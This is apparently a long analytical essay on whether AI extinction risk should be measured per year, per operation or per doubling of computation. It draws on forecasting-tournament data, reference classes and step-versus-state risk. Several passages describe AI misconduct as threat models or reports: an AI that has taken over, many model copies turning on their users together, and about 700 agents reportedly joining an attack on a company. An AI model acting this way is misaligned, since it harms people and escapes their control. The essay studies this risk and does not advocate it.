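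The threshold rule avoids the dilemma because it assigns all the risk to the point when the capability arrives. If the risk this century is 10%, the chance of survival remains 90% even if ten billion times as much computation follows, provided that the capability arrives this century and no second dangerous capability arises later.

### Hazards that rise with consumption

Growiec and Prettner describe another way risk could grow more slowly than computation. They consider a world in which an AI system has taken over and cares about people, but can't correct its goals when rapid economic growth has dangerous side effects. These might include pollution, a lethal bioweapon, or the loss of purpose in an automated world. The yearly extinction hazard, m, depends on human consumption, C(t), where t is the time since the takeover and C = 1 is the minimum people need to survive.

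Although the hazard depends on consumption rather than computation, the two are closely related in this model. Once AI has automated all production, the economy's growth rate depends on how fast computing hardware and robots accumulate. If people consume a constant fraction of output, consumption grows at the same rate as the economy.

An older formula, which Growiec and Prettner take from earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, raises consumption to a power and allows spending on safety to bring the hazard down. If the power is one, nobody spends on safety and consumption grows in step with computation, this is the same as constant hazard per operation. Growiec and Prettner choose two milder functions for their own calculations. In one, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption:

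m(t) = ε log C(t).

The parameter ε sets the strength of the effect. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the yearly hazard, instead of doubling it. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, then log C(t) = gt. The hazard in year t is εgt, the cumulative hazard is εgt²/2, and the probability of surviving to year t is

M(t) = e^(−εgt²/2).

The probability of survival approaches zero over time, so extinction is eventually certain. The expected time until extinction is √(π / 2εg). For example, if ε is 0.001, it is about 177 years when consumption grows at 5% a year and about 72 years when it grows at 30%. Growth six times as fast shortens the expected time by a factor of only about 2.4.

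The other function puts a ceiling, m̄, on the hazard:

m(t) = m̄ (1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1))).

Growiec and Prettner set ζ, which controls how quickly the hazard approaches its ceiling, to 0.00005. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at 30% a year, the hazard reaches half that ceiling after about 32 years and soon levels off.

A ceiling on the hazard delays extinction but doesn't prevent it. In a footnote about dangers unrelated to AI, Growiec and Prettner point out that any constant hazard m above zero makes extinction certain eventually, with an expected lifespan of 1/m. The same reasoning applies once the hazard from AI has levelled off. In one of their cases, with growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and moderately high aversion to risk, a planner acting for humanity would accept a ceiling of at most 0.0088% a year. At that level, the expected wait for extinction is about 11,000 years.

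Under both functions, the hazard per operation falls enormously because computation grows exponentially while the yearly hazard rises slowly or levels off. But if growth never ends, lasting survival requires the yearly hazard itself to fall towards zero, fast enough that its sum over all years is finite.

### What published forecasts assume

Comparing the rules with published forecasts requires probabilities of extinction from AI for several dates, and few people have published these. The best set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on various risks. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the median probabilities that AI will cause extinction or reduce the population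 below 5,000. Superforecasters put the risk at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The AI experts gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%.

The table below compares these forecasts with the rules by what fraction of the risk to 2100 comes early, regardless of the size of that risk. It assumes that AI computation grows 2.5-fold a year until the start of 2035 and then stays level. The share rule and the constant-hazard rule have one row because they give practically the same result when the total risk is this small.

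| Forecast or rule | Part of the risk to 2100 that falls by the end of 2030 | Part that falls by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 8% |
| AI experts | 0.7% | 37% |
| Equal risk each year | 10% | 36% |
| Share rule or constant-hazard rule | 0.04% | 25% |
| Doubling rule | 49% | 91% |

The superforecasters' estimates come closest to the share rule, though they place less of the risk before 2050 than the rule does. The experts' estimate for 2050 almost exactly matches equal risk per year. Their estimate for 2030 is about one-fifteenth of the figure from equal risk per year and about fifteen times the figure from the share rule. The doubling rule gives much higher figures than either group's estimates, because most of the doublings in this forecast of computation happen before 2035.

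The share rule's match with the superforecasters' forecasts depends on assuming that computation stops growing in 2035. If growth continued until the end of 2050, the rule would place only about 0.00000002% of the risk to 2100 before the end of 2030, and about 2% before the end of 2050. Because the path of computation can be chosen so freely, a fairly good match is weak evidence that anyone used the rule.

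Testing the threshold rule requires forecasts of when the dangerous capability will arrive. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If extinction followed immediately in 1% of such cases, the risk by 2030 would be 0.01%, a hundred times the extinction risk they forecast. The rule fits their forecasts better if extinction comes some years after AGI arrives.

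After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction. The AI experts gave medians of 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200. This is close to the threshold rule, because nearly all of the risk falls within a few decades of AGI's arrival. Superforecasters gave 1% and 3%, so they placed most of the risk more than thirty years after AGI arrives. The question covered extinction from any cause, so some of the increase after 2100 may reflect dangers other than AI.

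The participants' written arguments are also closer to the threshold rule than to any of the others. Hadshar reports that the main disagreements were about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way of killing everyone. Computation came up mostly when participants argued about whether scaling laws would continue to hold and so make advanced AI possible. These laws are observed patterns in how AI models improve with more computation and data. The summary of the participants' arguments doesn't include the idea that risk accumulates with each operation.

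Superforecasters didn't think that enough computation would bring transformative AI by itself. FRI put their tournament forecasts of the cost of computing and the growth of spending on it into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation that transformative AI might require. The model gave a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070, but when FRI asked superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%. Someone who used the model's date in the threshold rule would therefore assign far more risk to the years before 2070 than the superforecasters would.

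A 2023 survey of AI researchers extends the comparison beyond 2100. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that their mean estimate of extinction risk within 100 years was 14.4%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for a question with no time limit, which asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. By these figures, about 89% of the risk falls in the first century. Under the share rule, the next hundred years would then have to contain about 89% of all future computation, which is only possible if computing nearly stops afterwards. More likely, the researchers expect the risk per operation to fall, or they didn't think about the distant future. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the one without a time limit.

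More recent forecasts concern a smaller disaster than extinction. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

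In the rapid scenario, the risk is roughly 0.2 percentage points a year until 2050 and 0.1 a year afterwards. This is much closer to equal risk per year than to the share rule. If computation levels off in 2035, the risk by 2030 would be about 0.004% under the share rule, instead of 1%.

The rapid scenario also directly tests the threshold rule, because it fixes when powerful AI arrives. If the danger came only with that arrival, most of the 10% should fall by 2030 or soon after. Instead, nine-tenths of it falls after 2030 and half after 2050. In the slow scenario, half of the risk to 2100 also falls after 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expects AGI by 2050, so the slow scenario alone would fit the threshold rule. But the date of arrival can't be the whole explanation, because the split is the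 same when powerful AI arrives twenty years earlier.

No single rule fits all of these forecasts. The threshold rule comes closest overall, but only if some danger remains for decades after the capability arrives. On that view, the number of operations matters mainly because it helps the capability arrive sooner.

The forecasts can't show whether this view is correct. Nobody has been able to check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, so for dates after 2030 the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. A good score shows that someone understands forecasters' opinions, but not necessarily AI. The people with the best scores tended to give lower risks, but Hadshar warns that little evidence links such scores to accuracy over decades.

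The forecasters behind these medians also disagreed enormously. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but one of them put it at 21.9% in the first stage of the tournament. A curve drawn through the medians for different years may not match any individual's beliefs about timing.

The superforecasters' forecasts for the price of computing and for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 had also proved inaccurate by the time FRI summarised the results. Even if the true risk does follow computation, they were working from the wrong forecast of computation.

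## Reasons to let the risk follow computation

Forecasts can't show whether extinction risk builds up with computation, so the case for that idea must rest on arguments. The four worth taking seriously all give reasons to stop measuring the risk per year, but most of them support measuring it per doubling of computation rather than per operation.

### Every run is a chance of failure

The simplest argument is that a capable AI system has a small chance of doing something catastrophic each time it runs. More computation means more runs, so the overall chance of catastrophe rises with computation, much as a driver's chance of a crash rises with the distance driven.

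If the runs are independent, this leads straight to the constant-hazard rule. Suppose that each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The chance that a million runs cause it is then

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

But copies of one model are not independent. They share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. That is far more than unrelated faults would explain.

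A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fatal flaw. If it does, each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, and if it doesn't, no run can. The average risk of a single run is still one in a million, but the chance that n runs cause extinction is now

0.1 × (1 − e^(−n/100,000)).

| Number of runs | Risk if runs fail independently | Risk if all runs share one possible flaw |
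|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10% |

For the first ten thousand runs, the two columns barely differ. After a million, the risk from a shared flaw has stopped rising, because a flawed model would almost certainly have failed by then. If the first million runs have gone well, the next million still carry a 63% risk if the runs are independent, but only about a 1 in 200,000 risk if they share one possible flaw.

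A defender of the exposure argument can point out that developers keep releasing new models, and each may have a new flaw. Ten models with independent 10% chances of a fatal flaw would carry a total risk of about 65%. But this risk depends on the number of models. A company that releases one leading model a year adds one chance of a flaw per year, however much computation the model uses. The chances may also not be independent, since developers train successive models in similar ways.

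A better defence is that a flaw may cause failure only in rare circumstances, so more runs make it likelier that some copy meets them. Nobody knows how rare those circumstances are, so suppose the chance of a flawed model failing on any one run could be anything from one in a trillion to one, with each factor of ten equally likely. A thousand runs would then expose most flaws that cause failure more than once in a thousand runs, and a million runs would also expose most of the rarer flaws, down to one failure in a million. The range spans twelve factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in runs, whether from a thousand to ten thousand or from a billion to ten billion, adds about a twelfth of the original 10%, or 0.8 percentage points. More runs still add risk, but the risk grows as the doubling rule predicts.

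Shared flaws can also make a catastrophe more likely. One misbehaving copy probably couldn't kill everyone, because people and other AI systems would stop it. Suppose a catastrophe requires at least 500 of 1,000 copies to turn on their users at the same time, and each copy has a 10% chance of doing so. If the copies act independently, about 100 will turn on their users, and the chance that at least 500 will is less than 10^−200. If one shared cause determines what all of them do, the chance is 10%. The usual extinction scenarios therefore seem to require shared failures, which prevent a forecaster from treating every run as a separate trial.

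One published estimate, in Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, does start from AI accidents. It combines the frequency of "critical" incidents involving AI systems with an estimate of how likely such an incident is to kill eight billion people, and puts the risk at about 0.014% over ten years and 0.072% over fifty. The second figure is five times the first, as expected if incidents happen at a constant yearly rate. If they instead increased 2.5-fold a year, in line with the low estimate for AI chips, the ten-year total would be about 640 times as large, and the risk would be about 9%. Freitas-Groff calls the method a "tenuous and poor fit", so neither ten-year figure deserves much confidence, but the difference between them comes entirely from assuming that incidents increase with computation.

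### When years stop being comparable

Counting years also looks wrong if some years contain far more events than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The research effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because each year developers have about 2.5 times as much computing capacity for running models and the models become about ten times as efficient. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should therefore grow much faster than it does now.

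To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade, with people thinking no faster than they do now. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. This is equivalent to a century of ordinary technological progress during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

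To apply to extinction, this argument needs two premises: that the danger comes from new technologies and decisions about them, and that some years will contain many times more of both than others. Those years should then carry more of the risk. If people can't make decisions faster, a year with ten years' worth of progress might carry more than ten times the risk of a normal year. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't go that far. They say they aren't claiming that faster progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

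Counting years can go wrong, as estimates based on the historical record show. Vasco Grilo has put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about 10^−7. Grilo starts from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a risk of 10^−5 per decade. Grilo then lowers the estimate because humans live all over the world and are less vulnerable than other mammals to competing species and changes in climate. Axios reported a figure from Evan Hubinger of over 10% for the next decade, which is a million times as high.

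The mammal figure is reasonable for natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) estimates the risk from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years. A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would have given us less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, so the true risk is probably below that too. The longer record of the genus Homo suggests a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000, which is close to the figure for mammals.

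However, those years contained no advanced AI, and almost none of them contained a computer. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes Grilo's wager on whether people will survive AI until the end of 2027. In a discussion of the bet, Grilo broke an extinction risk of 10^−7 into two factors, a 0.1% chance that the world economy grows by at least 30% in a single year by 2027 and a 0.01% chance of extinction if it does. Colbourn, who thinks superhuman AI is quite likely to kill everyone, was surprised by Grilo's confidence and objected that 99.99% of the last million years had no significant technology. Grilo replied that it was unclear whether extinction risk had risen in the last 100 years, and pointed to Freitas-Groff's work as a source of priors.

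Grilo chose the 0.1% and the 0.01% to fit the original estimate, so they don't support it independently, but they do make the disagreement clearer. The lifespan of mammals provides little evidence about either number, and the 0.01% is a risk per event. Someone could accept everything Grilo says about mammals and still put the chance of extinction after an economic explosion at 5%.

Freitas-Groff gives separate estimates for ten years, fifty years and a single event, such as the invention of superhuman AI. The estimates come from several reference classes, which are groups of past cases that might resemble that event.

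| Reference class | Risk in ten years | Risk in fifty years | Risk per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.12% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 1.6% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Weighted average of all classes | 1.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

The risk from asteroids and similar threats is five times as high over fifty years as over ten. The risk of a product defect doesn't change with time, because the product either has the defect or it doesn't. A forecaster's choice of reference class therefore partly determines how the estimated risk depends on time.

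The estimates for intelligent species measure time in computation. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out over roughly 36,000 years after humans arrived. A superhuman AI would presumably act much faster than Stone Age hunters, so Freitas-Groff uses benchmarks from Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines to work out the "computational equivalent" of ten or fifty years. This difference in speed is a sensible reason to prefer computation to years when comparing such different minds, but the result still depends heavily on which species count as intelligent. The extinction rate is 50% if only humans count, about 6% if the other great apes count too, because none of them is known to have wiped out other species, and 0.1% if all primates count.

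None of this means that a forecaster should weight years by raw computation. Suppose that technology advances ten times as fast as now for one decade and then returns to its present pace for ninety years. Suppose also that the rate of computation grows 2.5-fold a year during the fast decade and then levels off. The fast decade's share of the century depends on what the forecaster counts. (This example is illustrative, and doublings here are of all AI computation to date.)

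| What counts | Fast decade's share of the century |
|---|---|
| Years | 10% |
| Technological progress | 53% |
| Doublings of computation | 67% |
| Operations | 1.2% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument implies that we should worry most about the fast decade. Counting operations gives that decade even less weight than counting years does, because computers perform far more operations in the slower decades that follow. The first decade would still get little weight if technology kept advancing at the faster pace for the rest of the century. It would then contain 10% of the progress but only 1.2% of the operations.

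Within the fast decade, allocating risk in proportion to computation at least puts more of it in later years than in the present one, but it exaggerates the difference. If computation grew 25-fold a year, as AI research effort might, the last year would contain 96% of the decade's computation, and so 96% of its risk. A tenfold speed-up in progress doesn't justify putting that much of the risk in one year.

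### Equal weight for every operation

The share rule is also defensible as a prior. If extinction happens, it happens at some point in the sequence of future computational operations, and there is no reason in advance to think one operation is a more likely point than another. Each operation should therefore have the same chance, and a period's risk should be proportional to its share of all future operations.

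William MacAskill makes a similar argument about people in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), using the self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, before looking at other evidence, a person should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Someone in Scotland who knows nothing else should put their chance of being among the 100 funniest people there at 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

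Strong enough evidence could overcome such a low prior. The Bayes factor, the standard measure of evidence, is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that a medical trial that barely reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians call 100 decisive. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI are that strong, and thinks that a person who seems to be living at the most important time in history has more likely made a mistake.

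The share rule requires even stronger evidence. Suppose the total risk is 20% and this century contains 10^−10 of all future computation, as in the earlier example. The prior risk this century is then 2 × 10^−11, and raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of more than five billion. Anyone who adopts the rule while expecting such a large future has practically decided to ignore evidence of danger this century.

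Mogensen raises two objections to MacAskill's argument, and both affect the computation version. The first is that averaging over an unknown total can make the prior many orders of magnitude higher. The second is that MacAskill's hypothesis, that people today are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live, can only be true if humanity doesn't die out soon. But many people call this the hinge of history because they think humanity might die out soon.

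The same problem arises when a forecaster divides extinction risk by a fixed amount of future computation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people die out this century and that all computing stops when they do. In that case, this century contains all the computation that will ever happen. Its average share must then be at least 10%, however much computation there would have been if people had survived, so the share depends on the risk it was supposed to determine. (If a hostile AI kept the computers running after everyone died, the total could still be huge, and this particular problem would disappear.)

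MacAskill had partly anticipated this in a note added in March 2020 to an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019). He explained that the prior of 1/n applies only if civilisation is known to last for n centuries, and that the discussion could focus on cases with an enormous future. That focus makes sense for someone deciding whether to save money for later generations, but it doesn't help someone estimate when extinction would happen, because it leaves out the cases in which extinction comes early.

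In a comment on the 2019 post, Toby Ord objects to the equal prior. He argues that the prior should decline over time because extinction can happen only once. If the risk per century is known and constant, the chance that extinction comes in a given century declines exponentially. If the risk is unknown, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next century after n centuries without extinction. Ord prefers a variant that gives 1/(2n + 2).

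Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so these rules put the chance of a pivotal event such as extinction this century at about 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. But Ord prefers to count lifetimes rather than centuries. About one-twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to 1 in 20 or 1 in 40. Counting lifetimes therefore raises the estimate a hundredfold, more than most evidence could.

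In Laplace's version, if the event hasn't happened before a tenfold stretch of time begins, the chance that it happens during that stretch is about 90%. This conditional chance is the same for every stretch. Ord says that the unconditional chance is also the same, which isn't quite right, because it falls from 90% to 9% to 0.9% and so on. The doubling rule follows the same pattern with smaller numbers.

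Applying Ord's approach directly to computation gives an absurd result. Under Laplace's version, the chance of surviving while total computation grows is the old total divided by the new one. If total computation grows 2.5-fold a year, the chance of extinction in the next year is 60%. The chance of surviving five such years would have been 1%, yet people have survived at least that many. Ord's preferred variant gives a 37% chance of extinction in the next year and a 10% chance of surviving five years.

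So the rule has to start from a much lower risk. Ord accepts that the rule needs adjusting, and suggests estimating how long it would take for each kind of event to have an even chance of happening. A forecaster who lowers the hazard per doubling until it fits the record of survival ends up with the doubling rule again. That record limits how large the hazard can be but doesn't determine its exact size.

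MacAskill had several objections to Laplace's rule. It gives the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions will follow. If there are only ever three people, their chances of being the most influential add up to three-quarters, although one of them must be. Its answer also depends on whether the count starts with the first mammals, the first humans or the first computers.

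Ord replied that the rule is suitable mainly for events that prevent their own repetition, and that he wouldn't apply it to the strongest person in a population of known size. That seems right, and extinction clearly prevents its own repetition. Another commenter illustrated the difference with the name Steve. The first year in which anyone has the name probably comes early, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. MacAskill's equal prior is designed for questions about which time is the most influential, whereas the question about extinction is when an event first happens.

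The complaint about starting dates is much weaker when the forecaster counts computation instead of years or lifetimes. Nearly all computation is recent, so starting the count in 1945 gives almost the same total as starting it in 2015.

Another comment, probably by the researcher Carl Shulman, suggests testing priors against past events. An equal prior over a long future would have made it extremely unlikely that humanity would invent farming and reach the Moon in its first million years, which counts heavily against that prior. A reply points out that Ord's kind of prior also does badly, since it would have made it very unlikely that these events would take so long. Past events are therefore stronger evidence against the equal prior than for any particular alternative.

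A forecaster who can't decide between the rules could mix them. In the three-decade example, the share rule gives a risk of 0.2% for the first decade and the doubling rule gives 7.3%. Someone who is 90% confident in the share rule and 10% confident in the doubling rule should put the risk at about 0.9%, more than four times the share rule's estimate. A forecaster should therefore accept the share rule's very low estimates for the near future only if they are almost certain the rule is right.

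### Computation buys capability

The argument with the most data is that more computation makes AI more capable, and more capable AI is more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare GPT-2 with GPT-4, two language models that OpenAI released about four years apart. GPT-2 usually wrote grammatical nonsense, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about science and law. OpenAI used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute to train GPT-4 as it used for GPT-2.

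Tom Davidson's report on AGI timelines gave an early version of this argument. It counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used so far as one trial. If that amount grows fivefold a year, there are about 160 trials a year, and if it grows 2.5-fold, about 90. If it stopped growing, there would be no more trials, even if the world's computers did more operations every year. Davidson therefore treated computation as a measure of how far developers had got, and counted its proportional increase.

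Measurements of capability since then mostly support that choice. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so the score has risen by roughly 6 points per doubling of computation. If the score had increased in proportion to training computation, a gain of 14 points in one year would have been followed by gains of 70 and 350 in the next two.

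The relationship isn't exact. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, although it estimates that training computation grew about fivefold a year over the whole period since 2020. Something else must have contributed, possibly improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use. MacAskill and Moorhouse, citing an informal estimate from Anthropic, put these improvements at about threefold a year in effective compute. A forecaster who looked only at training computation would have missed the acceleration.

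Equal steps up the index also need not add equal amounts of danger, because small differences in ability can have large effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. If danger works in a similar way, it could multiply with each step up the index, and counting operations might be the right way to measure it.

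For the risk to grow in proportion to computation, the hazard would have to double about every 6 points on the index. GPT-6 Astra, at 17 points above GPT-5, would then be about seven times as dangerous. That isn't absurd, but nobody has measured how the risk of extinction changes with the index, and there is no particular reason for the hazard to double every 6 points rather than every 3 or 20. Danger could also appear suddenly, once a system is able to overpower people. A forecaster who doesn't know what score that requires would naturally give each further point a similar chance of being the threshold, which again means equal risk per doubling of computation.

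As long as capability rises by the same amount each year, equal risk per point of capability is also equal risk per year. When the growth rate of computation changes, computation becomes a more useful guide to risk than the calendar. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as the supply of power. Including gains from better algorithms, they project that effective compute will grow about fivefold a year over the next decade, down from more than tenfold now. The number of doublings per year would then fall by about 30%, and under the doubling rule the yearly risk would fall with it. Under the constant-hazard rule, each year would still be more dangerous than the one before.

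## Reasons the risk may not follow computation

The danger of human extinction from advanced AI could come from a single change, such as the creation of AI that people can't control, and largely disappear if that change goes well. Computation done afterwards would then add little risk, however much of it there was. The arguments for tying extinction risk to computation depend on the assumption that people stay in danger as long as computers keep running.

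### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, while a step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition. Asteroids are a state risk because, unless people learn to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

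*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery. Severe heart disease is a state risk, because the patient has a small chance of dying each day and these chances add up for as long as the disease goes untreated. Surgery is a step risk. It is much more likely to kill the patient immediately, but a patient who survives it can expect many more years of life, and the surgical risk doesn't grow with those years.

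A step can carry the same risk whether it takes a month or a decade, because the danger comes from the changes people make along the way. If building superintelligence takes a fixed set of discoveries, and each has some chance of ending in disaster, then working faster packs the same danger into less time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this with a hazard rate that depends on the speed of progress. Leaving out the effect of safety policy, it is

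δ = Ȧ^ζ × f(A),

where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, and f(A) is the danger of the discoveries made at that level. The exponent ζ sets how strongly speed affects the hazard. Since the time spent at each level is inversely proportional to speed, the cumulative hazard for the whole step is

H = ∫ Ȧ^(ζ−1) f(A) dA.

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk, because doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, perhaps because people have less time to notice mistakes. This is why the EA Forum entry says only that step risk is "not generally" a function of duration.

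A step risk also need not depend on the number of operations. Suppose developers would need 10^29 FLOP to build the first superintelligent system, but a better algorithm reduces this to 10^27. If the system is just as likely to be hostile, the extinction risk is the same, but the risk per operation is 100 times higher. Computation can still matter because it brings the step closer. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of part of Bostrom's book, reports that he considers the state risks of the world before AI low compared with the step risk from AI. This is a big reason he thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable.

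The number of steps in AI's development grows much more slowly than the number of operations, because developers have used far more computation for each major generation of AI than for the one before. The risk may therefore not follow computation even if, as a defender of the share rule might reply, AI arrives in many steps, each with its own risk. Bostrom accepts that there may be no single moment of launch, though he expects the structure of his argument to carry over to a gradual launch.

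### Estimating the risk per transition

People who think of AI as a step risk, meaning a risk tied to a particular transition, can believe that the risk is high this century without expecting it to stay high. In an online discussion of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, one contributor recommended estimating the risk per transition instead of per century, and compared AI to raising the sail on a boat.

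In the contributor's example, a sailor has a 50% chance of falling in while raising the sail and is otherwise practically safe. Nobody knows when the sailor will try, and the voyage could last for many centuries. The contributor applies Laplace's rule, starting one century ago, which gives a 1 in 2 chance of an attempt in the past century. Since none took place, the chance of an attempt in the next century is 1 in 3. After N more centuries without an attempt, the chance for the following century is 1/(N + 3).

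The risk of falling in over the next century is therefore one in six, or about 17%. For later centuries, we also have to multiply by the chance that the sailor hasn't yet tried, which is 2/(N + 2). The risk in the century that begins N centuries from now is

1/2 × 2/(N + 2) × 1/(N + 3) = 1 / ((N + 2)(N + 3)).

In this illustrative calculation, the risk falls from 17% in the first century to 8% in the second and 0.01% in the hundredth. The danger has no obvious end point, but the total risk never exceeds 50%. Someone who assumed that the risk would stay at 17% per century would get very different results.

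| Centuries from now | Chance of survival if the risk stays at one in six | Chance of survival with one attempt to raise the sail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 16% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.000001% | 51% |

The example also conflicts with the share rule, because a third of the total risk falls in the first century. If computation grew tenfold each century for a hundred centuries, almost none of the risk would fall in the first century under the share rule.

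Another contributor objected that society is always moving from one condition to another, so calling AI a transition doesn't explain why the danger should fall afterwards. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, but the weapons have endangered people ever since, to a degree that depends on politics. The first contributor agreed that nuclear risk is mostly a state risk and said the sail was a way to organise the discussion, not evidence that the risk from AI will drop. A third person thought even nuclear risk looks like a transition over a long enough period, because the area the world's arsenals could destroy has shrunk.

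The objection is fair, because the arrival of AI could be dangerous in itself and also leave a lasting danger behind. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey seem to expect this, since they put much of the risk decades after powerful AI arrives. But the lasting danger needn't grow with computation either. If it depends on politics, as the danger from nuclear weapons does, the number of years it lasts may be a better measure of the risk than the amount of computation.

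### What a long future requires

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines what happens if the danger never falls. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, which Thorstad credits to Toby Ord, makes three assumptions: every century of human life has the same value v, every century has the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is an extinction. People survive one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

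v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

In the model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, where v is the value of one century, whatever the initial risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%, because a higher risk that continues in every later century makes surviving this one less valuable. Thorstad finds that if the risk is high, making later centuries more valuable only modestly increases the value of reducing it. If value grew as the square of the number of centuries, so that the hundredth was worth 10,000 times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would still be worth only 4.5 present centuries.

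We can restate this model with risk per operation instead of per century. Suppose this century has a 20% risk, computation grows tenfold each century, and every operation is equally dangerous. The first two centuries together have 11 times as much computation as the first alone, so the chance of surviving both is 0.8^11, or about 8.6%. The chance of surviving the third as well is 0.8^111, or about 2 in 100 billion. The table gives the expected value of the future, measured in present centuries. The last column is an illustrative calculation, not one of Thorstad's results.

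| Risk this century | Value if every century is equally dangerous | Value if every operation is equally dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3.2 |

In Thorstad's model, lowering this century's risk from 20% to 0.1% makes the future about 250 times as valuable. If the risk instead scales with the number of computing operations, the same reduction makes the future less than four times as valuable, because growth in computation soon makes even a very low starting risk high.

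Centuries with more computation may also be more valuable. If value grows in proportion to computation, the value of the future depends on how much computation people can expect before extinction. With a constant hazard per operation, that amount is at most 1/h times the present century's computation, where h is the cumulative hazard from that century's computation. A 20% risk this century makes h about 0.223, so the future is worth at most 4.5 times as much as this century, no matter how much computation the laws of physics allow.

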